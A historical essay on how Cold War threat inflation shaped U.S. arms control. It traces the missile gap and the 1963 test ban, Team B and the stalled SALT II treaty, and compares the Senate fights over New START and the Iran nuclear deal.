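CIA director Allen Dulles briefed Kennedy at his holiday home on 23 July 1960. Day's main evidence in *Of myths and missiles* is a letter from Dulles to Eisenhower, which confirms that the briefing covered Soviet missiles and bombers. When Kennedy asked how the United States stood in the missile race, Dulles said that was a question for the Defense Department. Eisenhower at first refused to let the secretary of defence brief Kennedy as well, but had changed his mind by the end of August.

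Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, takes the harsher view that CIA briefers told Kennedy during the campaign that there was no gap. That is hard to reconcile with what the agencies believed at the time. When Dulles answered Kennedy's questions, he kept close to the official estimates, which were still alarming. In February 1960 the agencies had written that, under current American plans, 1961 would be the Soviet Union's best opportunity to gain a clear advantage with its ICBMs. Dulles also passed on the view of Air Force intelligence, which was even more pessimistic.

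Kennedy's prediction that the Soviet Union would soon have more missiles was therefore close to the official forecast, though he left out how little evidence there was for it. Alsop's figure for 1961 was twice what the agencies had expected even from a crash programme, which makes it a much clearer case of threat inflation.

The evidence against Kennedy is stronger for the period after the election. In early February 1961 Robert McNamara, his secretary of defence, told reporters there was no gap. The White House denied the story, and Kennedy said it was "premature to reach a judgment". Manpearl finds that everyone in the administration knew the truth by March, yet Kennedy let the public go on believing in the gap because the belief helped him get larger defence budgets through Congress.

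### How far out the forecasts were

The first successful American spy satellite, part of the Corona programme, returned its film in August 1960. It photographed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, but analysts did not have large amounts of useful imagery until December, after the election. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

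Even then the official figures took months to change. In a memorandum of 6 September 1961, since published by the State Department, intelligence officials wrote that their estimate of 50 to 100 launchers was "probably too high". Other estimates within the government ranged from "a few" to 125. Later that month the agencies settled on 10 to 25. The true number was four, according to Day and the historians who spoke at the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

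The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list what each agency had forecast a year earlier. The table's figures from the 1950s are for all missiles, while those from 1960 onwards are for either launchers or missiles on launchers.

| Who made the forecast, and when | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, November 1957 | – | 500 by the end of 1962 |
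| Joseph Alsop, summer 1958 | 1,000 during 1961 | 2,000 during 1963 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Main official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | – |
| Main official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | – |
| Later findings | 4 | 205–235 by mid-1964 |

The last figure comes from a later intelligence estimate, also published by the State Department. It shows that the Soviet Union did eventually build a substantial force, using newer missiles than the clumsy model it tested in 1957. The Army and Navy's forecast of 200 for mid-1963 was only about a year too early.

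### Three sources of error

Much of the error came from real uncertainty. One photograph could prove that a missile base existed, but to show that there were no others, the agencies had to search a huge country. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* shows that in August 1960 they could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the known test range. They also had no direct evidence of how fast the Soviet Union was producing missiles.

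American analysts tried to work out what Soviet planners would want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy the bases of American bombers, but the answer changed so much with the assumptions that they didn't consider it reliable. Army intelligence objected that the long, fruitless search for missiles was important evidence, and that dismissing it led to overestimates. Soviet deception made the problem worse. Khrushchev hoped to hide his country's weakness while making threats over Berlin, and a president who dismissed those threats as bluff would have been taking a serious risk.

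The armed services' budget interests were another source of error. A large Soviet missile force would justify more American bombers and missiles, most of which would go to the Air Force. The Army and Navy had reason to prefer low figures because they competed with the Air Force for money, so few people in the CIA or Air Force took their dissent seriously. Officers at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed pictures of barns and medieval monasteries that they thought might hide missiles.

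Budget interests don't fully explain the high estimates. The Army and Navy wanted a low number, yet they expected the Soviet Union to have 50 missiles in mid-1961, more than ten times the actual number. The CIA had no missiles to buy, but its forecast was closer to the Air Force's than to the Army and Navy's. It did have its own interest, since it was trying to become an authority on military questions that the services regarded as theirs. But the nearly universal assumption that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to strike first probably did more to keep the estimates high.

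The services' interests mattered more once their forecasts reached people outside the government. Air Force officers leaked their own forecasts, and politicians and journalists often heard no others. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, also lacked other forecasts. They didn't know that some agencies expected only 50 Soviet missiles, so they tested their conclusions against 150 or 250, which they thought were cautious assumptions.

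RAND strategist Albert Wohlstetter offered a better argument for worrying. He warned in 1959 that a surprise attack might destroy American bombers on the ground, and that comparing the two sides' totals would not reveal this danger. Spreading out the bombers and putting missiles in submarines would make sense even if the Soviet force was fairly small. His estimate of the danger still depended on inflated figures, but a hawk could support these measures without believing in the missile gap.

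Electoral competition seems to have had little effect on the official estimates. The forecasts fell between 1957 and 1960, as the campaign intensified. They might have fallen faster in a calmer atmosphere, but there is no sign that politicians pushed them up. Candidates and columnists repeated the highest figures and left out the doubts. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the estimates contributed to the crisis but denies that they caused it. The CIA had a reputation to defend, but the timing of the falling forecasts supports its account.

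### The build-up and Khrushchev's response

The Kennedy administration built about 1,000 ICBMs. The historian Timothy Naftali told an audience at the Kennedy Library that when Kennedy asked McNamara why the country needed so many, the answer was political, because no one wanted to be responsible if the Soviet Union began a major programme and overtook the United States a few years later. The 1960 campaign may have made it harder for Kennedy to order fewer missiles. But he also wanted a wider range of military forces for reasons unrelated to the gap, and the Air Force would have pressed for more missiles whoever had won.

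In the autumn of 1961 the deputy secretary of defence finally announced, in a speech for the administration, that the United States was ahead. Naftali thinks that this frightened Khrushchev, who could no longer deter the Americans by bluffing and so put pressure on them around the world, which led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev had other reasons for sending missiles to Cuba, so the speech is at most part of the explanation. Still, the episode suggests that correcting an exaggerated threat can be dangerous when the rival has been relying on the exaggeration for protection.

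The crisis also led Kennedy to push harder for a ban on nuclear tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. He hoped to reduce tension with the Soviet Union and respond to public fears about radioactive fallout.

### How the test ban passed the Senate

Official talks on a test ban began in 1955, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. For most of the next eight years, negotiators sought a ban on every kind of nuclear test. When they met in Moscow in July 1963, they failed to agree on how to monitor underground tests, as they had many times before. Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water were much easier to detect, so they settled for a Limited Test Ban Treaty covering only those.

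Kennedy then needed the consent of two thirds of the senators voting, many of whom would be guided by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The Chiefs had set conditions for an acceptable treaty. The Soviet Union must not have an important technical advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty, successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance, and withdrawal had to be simple. A treaty that fell short on the first two conditions had to offer enough other benefits to compensate.

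The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, shows that the treaty had technical disadvantages for the United States. The Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful bombs, and the United States could not catch up without testing in the atmosphere, which the treaty banned. But the Chiefs had never considered the largest bombs important. They also thought the treaty might divide the Soviet Union from China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and that these benefits outweighed the disadvantages.

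Their greatest worry was that the treaty would produce "euphoria" in the West and make people less willing to pay for defence. They therefore made their support depend on four safeguards, which the United States could carry out without Soviet agreement:

1. An extensive and continuing programme of underground nuclear tests.
2. Modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists.
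3. The ability to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly.
4. Better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity, including any violations of the treaty.

Senators wanted to be sure that the government would keep these promises. The Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, went to see Kennedy, who gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" in a letter of 10 September. The letter covered the safeguards and several other concerns, including Cuba and East Germany. It did much to win over Dirksen, whose support brought in other senators. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the treaty needed.

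The safeguards resemble the side payments in the model by Kreps and colleagues, and they meant that the development of nuclear weapons continued. The treaty kept most new fallout out of the air but did far less to slow the arms race. In 1971 a senior Pentagon official said that without the underground testing done since 1963, the United States would have had much less effective missiles than its new Poseidon and Minuteman III.

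Some of the promises became cheaper over time. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests at short notice was expensive, and underground testing had made atmospheric tests less useful, so President Gerald Ford reduced the requirement to a basic capability in 1976. The United States continued testing underground until September 1992, and Congress ended funding for the atmospheric testing capability in 1993. Supporters of arms control could also welcome the safeguard of better monitoring, since it made cheating harder to hide.

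### Whether the missile gap cost an agreement

The missile gap did not block the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and it probably wasn't the main reason a comprehensive ban failed. In July 1963, almost two years after the US government had corrected its estimates of Soviet missiles, negotiators again failed to agree on how to monitor underground tests. If fear of Soviet missiles had been the chief obstacle, they should have been able to agree on a comprehensive ban by then.

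The negotiators had already exempted underground tests before the Chiefs set their conditions, so the safeguards did not narrow the text of the treaty. The Chiefs obtained a promise that the United States would make full use of the exemption. That promise reduced the treaty's effect on the arms race. The Chiefs acted out of a general distrust of the Soviet Union. By August 1963 they no longer believed in a missile gap and described the United States as clearly ahead in its ability to fight a strategic nuclear war.

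The 1961 correction to the missile gap estimates may even have helped the treaty pass. The Chiefs judged that secret Soviet tests would barely affect the overall military balance, partly because it favoured the United States. They would have found this harder to say if the Soviet Union had had the 700 missiles the Air Force once forecast for that summer.

The scare more plausibly delayed an agreement. For four years it gave American leaders a reason to fear looking weak, and it may have made them demand stricter monitoring than they would otherwise have accepted. But Khrushchev had his own reason to refuse inspectors, because he was using secrecy to hide how few missiles he had. The record doesn't show how much each side's fears contributed to the deadlock.

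It is also unclear how much Kennedy's hawkish campaign helped him in 1963. Senators may have trusted a president who had demanded more missiles and then built them, as the hawk's advantage would suggest. But by then the country had been through the Cuban crisis, the public was worried about fallout, and the Chiefs had their safeguards. Any of these could have won the 15 yes votes without which the treaty would have failed.

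## Team B and the failure of the SALT II treaty

In 1972, after about two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their first limits on long-range nuclear weapons. President Jimmy Carter signed a second treaty, SALT II, in June 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. Carter said he suspended the debate because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but by then critics had been campaigning against his policy, and President Gerald Ford's before it, for more than three years. Some of their arguments came from Team B, a group of outside experts that the CIA director had allowed to challenge the official estimates of Soviet power.

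### What the treaty would have limited

SALT II allowed each country up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers combined. The treaty text, in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, lowers that total to 2,250 from 1 January 1981. Up to 1,320 of these could be the most capable weapons, mainly missiles carrying several warheads that could hit separate targets.

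SALT II would have required the Soviet Union to cut its forces. At the signing, it declared 1,398 launchers for land-based missiles, 950 for submarine-based missiles, and 156 heavy bombers (Federation of American Scientists, 1979). The total was 254 above the treaty's final limit. But only 752 of the missiles had multiple warheads, so the Soviet Union could still have added several hundred missiles of that type.

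Opponents objected that Soviet missiles were larger and more powerful, and that the treaty did not compensate the United States for this. They also disliked a protocol restricting some new technologies, because technology was the main American advantage.

Verification was harder to settle. Each side would have relied on its own satellites, radar and intercepted signals, and supporters writing for the Federation of American Scientists said these could check every provision. But some weapons were hard to classify even in a good photograph. The SS-20, a mobile missile, could not reach the United States, so the treaty did not count it. Team B had pointed out in 1976 that it shared two stages and its launch equipment with the SS-16, which could reach the United States. Adding a third stage would turn an SS-20 into an SS-16, and the two looked the same on a covered launcher.

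The Backfire bomber caused a similar argument. Analysts could measure it from satellite photographs, but they had to estimate how much fuel it held and so whether it could reach American targets. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, the negotiators left it out of the totals in return for a Soviet promise not to equip it for in-flight refuelling. The revolution in Iran added to the doubts early in 1979 by closing American listening posts that had tracked Soviet missile tests.

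William Colby, who ran the CIA until early 1976, called verification "nothing more than the continuation of our normal intelligence process". It was true that the United States would watch Soviet weapons with or without a treaty, but a mistake could do more harm under a treaty, because the United States would be limiting its own forces on the assumption that the Soviet Union was doing the same.

### Pressure from both parties

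Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, had wanted tougher terms since SALT I. In 1972 he persuaded Congress to ask that any later treaty set American limits no lower than Soviet ones. SALT II met that demand, but Jackson still opposed it. Time's *Coming Closer to SALT II* names him as leader of the treaty's opponents, who argued that a bad agreement could be catastrophic.

Jackson ran for president in 1972 and 1976, so he could gain from looking tough. But he made much the same case after losing, which suggests conviction more than outbidding. On 15 February 1977 he sent Carter a memorandum on the talks, included in the National Security Archive's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. The next month Carter proposed far deeper cuts than the two sides had been discussing, and the Soviet government refused. Jackson may have encouraged him, but Carter had his own reasons.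 According to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), he came into office hoping for large reductions and found that gradual progress was more realistic.

Outbidding is easier to see among the Republicans. Anne Hessing Cahn, a former arms control official and a critic of Team B, describes the 1976 primaries in an article reprinted in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994). Ford had inherited détente, the policy of easing tension with the Soviet Union, from Richard Nixon. In January he told a television interviewer that abandoning it would be "very unwise". On 24 February he beat Ronald Reagan in New Hampshire by a single percentage point. Reagan then stepped up his attacks, saying that the Soviet Union was exploiting détente while the United States slipped into second place. In March Ford announced that he would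 stop using the word "détente", which surprised his staff.

Ford added that what mattered was what happened in the negotiations, and at first he may have changed little except his vocabulary. But he soon postponed signing a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions from 12 May to 28 May, which Cahn attributes to panic over his loss to Reagan in the Nebraska primary. The delay did no lasting harm, but it suggests that his advisers thought signing an agreement with Moscow would lose him votes in his own party.

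Also in March, five prominent critics of détente met for lunch in Washington and agreed to form the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group to warn the public about Soviet power. One of them was Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the 1972 agreements. The group published its founding statement nine days after Carter won the election, warning of a "Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup".

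Nitze had a considered objection to SALT II, one that someone could hold without exaggerating Soviet strength or running for office. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, Carter believed that the treaty would make Congress more willing to pay for new weapons. Nitze expected a modest treaty to reduce support for those weapons and lead to worse bargains later. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had similarly feared in 1963 that a test ban would produce "euphoria".

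### How Team B came about

In 1974 Albert Wohlstetter, the strategist who had warned in the 1950s about vulnerable bombers, accused the CIA of systematically underestimating how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens who reviewed intelligence for the White House, took up the complaint. Its members included the physicist Edward Teller. In August 1975 the board's chairman proposed that outsiders examine the CIA's secret data and produce a competing analysis.

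Colby put the board off. One of his officials observed that the proposal could look like an attempt to create a second organisation whose conclusions Teller and his allies would prefer. The board tried again in April 1976, after George Bush had replaced Colby. Bush's senior analysts advised against it, but he checked with the White House and approved the plan on 26 May with the note "Let her fly!!" By then Reagan had won several primaries, which may explain why the White House agreed, but the idea predated them, as the board had first suggested it the previous summer.

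Two of the three B teams dealt with technical questions about the accuracy of Soviet missiles and defences against low-flying aircraft. The third examined Soviet aims, and "Team B" usually refers to this group. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. Board members helped to choose the participants, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) records that Pipes said at the first meeting, on 18 August, that he hoped to recruit Nitze. Nitze joined as an adviser.

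According to the group's own report, which the CIA has since released as *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the organisers deliberately picked experts known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did. The experts were asked to decide whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the official estimates suggested, and nobody asked a team to examine the case for a smaller threat. They had at most 12 weeks.

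### What Team B argued

Team B's main complaint was that the agencies relied too heavily on "hard" data from satellites and other technical sources, and gave too little weight to "soft" evidence of how Soviet leaders thought, such as military writings, speeches and Russian history. As a result, the team argued, analysts fell into "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders reasoned as Americans did. Americans generally saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the estimates assumed that the Soviets wanted nuclear weapons mainly to deter an attack. Team B read the Soviet evidence as showing that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win a nuclear war.

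The team also objected to judging each weapons programme separately. It argued that bombers, bomb shelters and submarine detection might each look unimportant but together amounted to a drive for superiority. This approach is reasonable when the evidence for each part is firm, but combining worst-case assessments produces the kind of very unlikely picture that Kaufmann described in his work on threat inflation.

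Team B concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority in every branch of its forces, that arms talks had not slowed the build-up, and that the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983. When its members then met the agencies' analysts to argue their case, the agencies sent fairly junior specialists against famous and articulate opponents, which the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence later called a mistake. The technical teams and the analysts learned from each other, but the argument over Soviet aims produced little agreement. The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees".

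Team B's conclusions soon became public. *The Boston Globe* printed a leak in October 1976, and *The New York Times* put the story on its front page on 26 December, after Bush met its reporter. Most of the evidence stayed secret until 1992, so the public could do little to check the conclusions before then.

The Senate committee thought that an outside review was legitimate but that the choice of members had "predetermined" the outcome. Gary Hart, a member of the committee, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker. Daniel Patrick Moynihan defended the exercise, writing that its purpose was to challenge the prevailing view, so it made sense to choose people who disagreed with that view. A similar team in 1962, he wrote, might have consisted of people who had doubted the missile gap. Malcolm Wallop complained that the committee had judged the quality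 of the two sides' work without asking which was right.

### Three claims and the later evidence

Later evidence partly answers Wallop's question. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have built "perhaps 500" Backfires by early 1984. According to The Space Review, it had 235 by then, and production ended in 1993 at just under 500. The force had about 20 aircraft in 1976, so reaching 500 by early 1984 would have taken about 65 a year. In 1982–83 American photo analysts found that the factory was making about 30 a year. William Perry, then deputy secretary of defence, told senators in 1993 that nobody making forecasts in the early 1980s could have foreseen Mikhail Gorbachev's changes, but those changes can't explain the 1984 shortfall, because Gorbachev took power only in 1985.

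The bomber's range mattered even more to the treaty. The Air Force put it at 5,400 nautical miles, while the CIA and the State Department estimated 3,525 to 4,150. The true figure was about 3,700. Team B made no estimate of its own. It argued that refuelling would make the Backfire an intercontinental bomber whatever its range, though it admitted that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft. Its report compared the Backfire with the American FB-111, a short-range bomber that the Air Force planned to refuel on its way to Soviet targets. This looks like the mirror-imaging that Team B had criticised. The Soviet Union never built up the tanker fleet that such missions would have needed.

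Second-hand evidence also suggests that someone tried to distort the range estimate. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which analysed the Backfire for the CIA, told the aviation writer Bill Sweetman that the head of Air Force intelligence had threatened the company's fighter contract to make its team change its numbers. The company refused. If the story is true, the pressure came from a general rather than a candidate for office.

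Team B also worried about the submarines that carried American nuclear missiles. The official estimate gave the Soviet Union little chance of learning to track them in the open ocean within ten years. Team B noted that Soviet scientists had spent heavily on detection methods that did not use sound, and found it hard to understand why no such system had appeared. It wrote that this absence could mean the Soviet Union had already deployed one. In 1993 Eleanor Chelimsky of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, told the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that submerged missile submarines were essentially invulnerable and even harder to detect than most people realised. Team B had claimed only that the chance of Soviet success was above zero, which was a fair objection to a very confident forecast, but it had treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet system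 as a sign that the Soviet Union had succeeded.

The third claim was that the civilian economy had never held back Soviet strategic forces and was unlikely to do so in the foreseeable future. In 1983 Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, testified that Soviet spending on new military hardware had been almost flat from 1976 to 1981. By his figures, growth in this spending had stalled at about the time Team B was describing an intense build-up that nothing had moderated. The figures don't prove that economic trouble caused the stall, and flat spending at a high level still buys many weapons every year.

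### Where the CIA's critics had a point

After overestimating Soviet missiles in the 1950s, U.S. intelligence agencies had underestimated them in the 1960s. In the middle of that decade they wrote that "we do not believe that the USSR aims at matching the United States" in long-range missiles. By 1968 they expected the USSR to soon overtake the United States in land-based launchers. People who remembered this had good reason to distrust reassuring forecasts, and the Senate committee agreed that the 1976 estimate contained too little about Soviet aims to be useful.

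The agencies had also underestimated the burden of Soviet military spending. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate from 6–8 per cent of the economy to 10–15 per cent. Cahn points out that the estimate rose because analysts had decided Soviet arms factories were less efficient than previously thought, so the same tanks and missiles cost the country more. Team B saw the new figure as proof of how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice for military power, but it was also a sign of economic weakness.

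Carter's officials paid little attention to Team B's report, and there is no direct evidence that it changed a senator's mind about the treaty. Its broader view did spread. Moynihan wrote in early 1978 that the idea of a Soviet drive for superiority had gone "from heresy to respectability". But he also noted that Les Aspin, a Democratic congressman, was using Soviet strength as an argument for SALT. Aspin had warned that without a treaty the United States would be entering a race in which it was already behind.

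### The count in the Senate

Carter had an early warning in 1977, when he chose Paul Warnke, a prominent advocate of arms control, to lead the American negotiators. The Senate approved him by 58 votes to 40, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 41*, which would have fallen short of the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* gives a later, fuller estimate by Alan Cranston, the Democrat responsible for counting votes. The last count below is one that Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks and then opposed the treaty, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*.

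| Count | For | Against | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on Warnke, March 1977 | 58 | 40 | – |
| Cranston, as the campaign for the treaty began | 40 firm, 10 leaning | 20 firm, 10 likely | 20 |
| Rowny, on late 1979 | About 55 | – | – |
| Needed if all 100 senators voted | 67 to approve | 34 to block | – |

By Cranston's count, Carter had to keep every senator leaning his way and win 17 of the 20 who were undecided, so his opponents needed only four of the undecided senators to block the treaty.

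Hearings opened in July 1979, and leaders expected a vote by October. Both governments strongly opposed any change to the text. Conservatives and liberals both attacked the treaty, as The Press' *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates* (1979) shows. Jake Garn, a conservative Republican, said it legalised a new arms race. Edmund Muskie, a liberal Democrat, was also troubled by the build-up it allowed. Another liberal, George McGovern, wondered whether the administration would ask for new weapons, including the large MX missile, to win support for the treaty. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, a dovish president can win endorsements by agreeing to such weapons. McGovern's concern suggests that Carter also had to consider that each concession to hawks risked losing votes among doves.

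The clearest outbidding during the ratification fight came from Frank Church, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, who supported the treaty but faced a hard re-election campaign in conservative Idaho. At the end of August he announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and he soon said that the Senate would not approve the treaty while the brigade remained. Soviet troops had been in Cuba since 1962. The dispute took up several weeks that Carter might have used to gather votes.

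The treaty still had a chance. *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* (Guidry, 1979) reported that in late October it passed what looked like one of its last major tests and gained the support of Robert Byrd, the Senate's Democratic leader. In November Church's committee approved it by nine votes to six. But Rowny remembered an Armed Services Committee report that listed more than a dozen serious errors, and 19 senators wrote to Carter with their concerns. Rowny thought the treaty had been "dead in the water" for months before Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in late December.

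On 3 January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate. The next day's New York Times headline, *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (1980), presented his request as an admission that the treaty had little chance. If Rowny's figure is right, Carter was 12 votes short before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. He might have found some of those votes in 1980, even in an election year, but the invasion made that practically impossible. It also gave the hawks an example of the behaviour they had predicted, since Team B had warned that Soviet leaders were becoming more willing to take risks.

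Outbidding was only one reason the treaty was short of votes. Some senators had sincere objections to the terms, and the Soviet Union had already angered many Americans by intervening in Angola.

### Keeping the limits without ratifying them

Reagan criticised SALT during the 1980 campaign and defeated Carter. When the two met that November, Carter urged him to honour the treaty's terms anyway, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Reagan did so as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar statement. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* dates the end of the American commitment to 1986. The treaty would have expired by then even if the Senate had approved it.

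The two governments therefore got much of what the treaty offered without ratifying it. Each could see roughly what the other was deploying, and neither wanted to give the other a reason to build more. Reagan could also keep to the limits without a Senate vote, and few people were likely to accuse him of being soft on the Soviet Union.

But the Soviet Union never made the reduction to 2,250. Informal restraint kept its total near the 1979 level, whereas ratification would have required it to remove about 250 launchers or bombers. The limits also lasted only as long as Reagan wanted them. *Senate Votes for Compliance With SALT II* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that in that October, after Reagan had abandoned the limits, the Senate voted 55 to 44 to keep alive a proposal that would have forced him to return to the main ones. Rowny remembered about the same level of support for the treaty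 itself in 1979. That was enough to advance an ordinary bill, but not to ratify a treaty or override a veto.

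## New START and the Iran nuclear deal compared

President Barack Obama made two major nuclear agreements with governments that many Americans distrusted. New START, a treaty signed with Russia in April 2010, limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 restricted Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. Republican leaders opposed both. The Senate approved New START anyway, and it stayed in force until February 2026, including through the first administration of Donald Trump, who disliked it. Majorities in both houses of Congress voted against the Iran deal, and Trump abandoned it in May 2018.

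### What each agreement required

The Iran deal was mainly about centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium for use in power stations or, with further enrichment, in bombs. American officials thought Iran could have produced enough material for one bomb in two or three months. The deal aimed to lengthen that time to about a year.

| | New START | Iran nuclear deal |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | United States and Russia | Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China |
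| Main limits | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | About 5,000 working centrifuges, enrichment to 3.67 per cent, and a 300 kg stockpile of enriched uranium |
| Verification | Satellites, exchanges of data, and up to 18 inspections a year in each country | International inspectors at Iran's nuclear sites, centrifuge workshops and uranium mills |
| Duration | 10 years, with one extension of up to 5 | 10 to 15 years for the main limits, up to 25 for some monitoring |
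| Legal form | Treaty | Political commitment |
| Key Senate vote | 71 to 26 in favour | 58 to 42 for moving to a vote on disapproval, which needed 60 |
| End | Expired on 5 February 2026 | The United States withdrew on 8 May 2018 |

New START placed the same limits on the United States and Russia. Under the Iran deal, Iran gave up equipment and uranium while the United States and its partners lifted sanctions, so an American critic could describe the deal as paying an enemy.

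### What New START's opponents wanted

Few people expected a fight when the American and Russian presidents signed New START, according to Brookings' *Senate Ratifies New START*. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) sets out opponents' arguments about the treaty's terms and the replies to them.

One worry among critics was that the United States would limit its missile defences to keep New START alive. The treaty's preamble recognised a link between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had said that it might withdraw if American defences grew too strong. Supporters answered that the preamble imposed no limits. The treaty's only restriction on missile defence was a ban on converting missile silos and submarine launchers to hold interceptors, and the United States had no plans to convert any.

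Critics also pointed out that the treaty did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons. Russia had more than 2,000 of these in service, while the United States kept about 200 in Europe. Supporters wanted limits on them too, but thought that Russia would discuss them only after New START was in force. The treaty also dropped the permanent American monitoring post outside a Russian missile factory. But all inspections had stopped when an earlier treaty expired in December 2009, and rejecting New START would not have brought them back.

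Electoral competition soon entered the debate. In July 2010 Mitt Romney, who was expected to seek the 2012 Republican presidential nomination, called New START Obama's "worst foreign policy mistake". Republicans had voiced little opposition until then, according to CBS News' *Romney Slams Obama over START Treaty with Russia*. A commentator in RealClearWorld's *Where Are the Republican Statesmen?* (2010) thought Romney was determined not to let Sarah Palin, another possible candidate, outflank him on the right. This is a critic's guess about his motives, but Romney's later conduct fits it. Thielmann noted in *Needed* that in October 2011, with the treaty in force, Romney's campaign promised only to review how it was being carried out.

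### The price of ratification

The senators who mattered most wanted money for nuclear weapons. In December 2009, before New START was signed, 41 senators, including every Republican, wrote to Obama with their requirements for the treaty and for modernising the weapons, according to the Congressional Record (2010). Forty-one votes were enough to block a treaty, so he had to take them seriously.

Jon Kyl of Arizona led the Republicans on the issue. In May 2010 the administration tried to satisfy him by promising an extra $10 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads, which brought the total to $80 billion. In November the Republicans gained six Senate seats, and Kyl then said he did not think the Senate could finish with the treaty that year. The Arms Control Association's *Senate Approves New START* quotes a Senate aide as saying that "the price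 for New START just went up". The next day the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2010) announced a plan to spend more than $85 billion, including $4.1 billion more over five years than it had proposed in May.

Obama decided to seek a vote in December without Kyl's support. If every senator voted, his side would need nine Republicans then, compared with 14 in the new Senate.

Kyl and Bob Corker of Tennessee had written to their Republican colleagues that they could not support cuts without adequate attention to modernisation. Obama met much of this demand. Corker voted for the treaty, but Kyl voted against it despite winning two amendments to the Senate's resolution of approval, which could commit the United States to more spending without changing the text agreed with Russia. John McCain also voted against the treaty after the Senate accepted his amendment on missile defence.

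The money seems to have been more persuasive to senators who wanted a reason to vote yes. Lamar Alexander, Corker's fellow senator from Tennessee, showed how a politician could support an arms treaty and still sound tough. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2010), he said the treaty left America "enough nuclear warheads to blow any attacker to kingdom come" and that Obama had committed himself to the $85 billion plan. The plan included more money for a uranium plant in Tennessee, which may have helped, but Alexander also cited the inspections, the views of military leaders, and the support of the last six Republican secretaries of state.

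The Senate approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 votes to 26. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65. Thirteen Republicans voted yes, including three who were about to leave the Senate and did not face re-election. The treaty would have passed even if those three had voted no.

In 2003 the Senate approved George W. Bush's arms treaty with Russia by 95 votes to none, although it contained no means of verification. New START had inspections and the backing of the military, yet Obama had to bargain for months to get it approved, and it won 24 fewer votes. The hawk's advantage would predict this difference, though the Senate had also become more partisan between the two votes.

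### Survival under Trump, and expiry

By September 2017 the United States had cut its deployed warheads from 1,800 to 1,393. Russia also met the limits, but in February 2018 it had only 527 deployed missiles and bombers, far below the ceiling of 700. That gives some support to critics who had said Russia's forces would shrink anyway.

Trump's first administration kept to New START, but its officials objected that the treaty did not cover China, Russia's shorter-range weapons or some of the new weapons that Russia was developing. In 2020 Trump's arms control envoy called it "deeply flawed" and tried to use a short extension to obtain a broader agreement, but the talks failed. The treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2021, 16 days after Trump left office. Two days before that date, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for five years. Biden did not need another Senate vote because the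 treaty the Senate had approved allowed the extension.

If New START had expired a month earlier, it would probably have ended under Trump, so it survived partly because of luck and partly because Senate approval gave it some protection.

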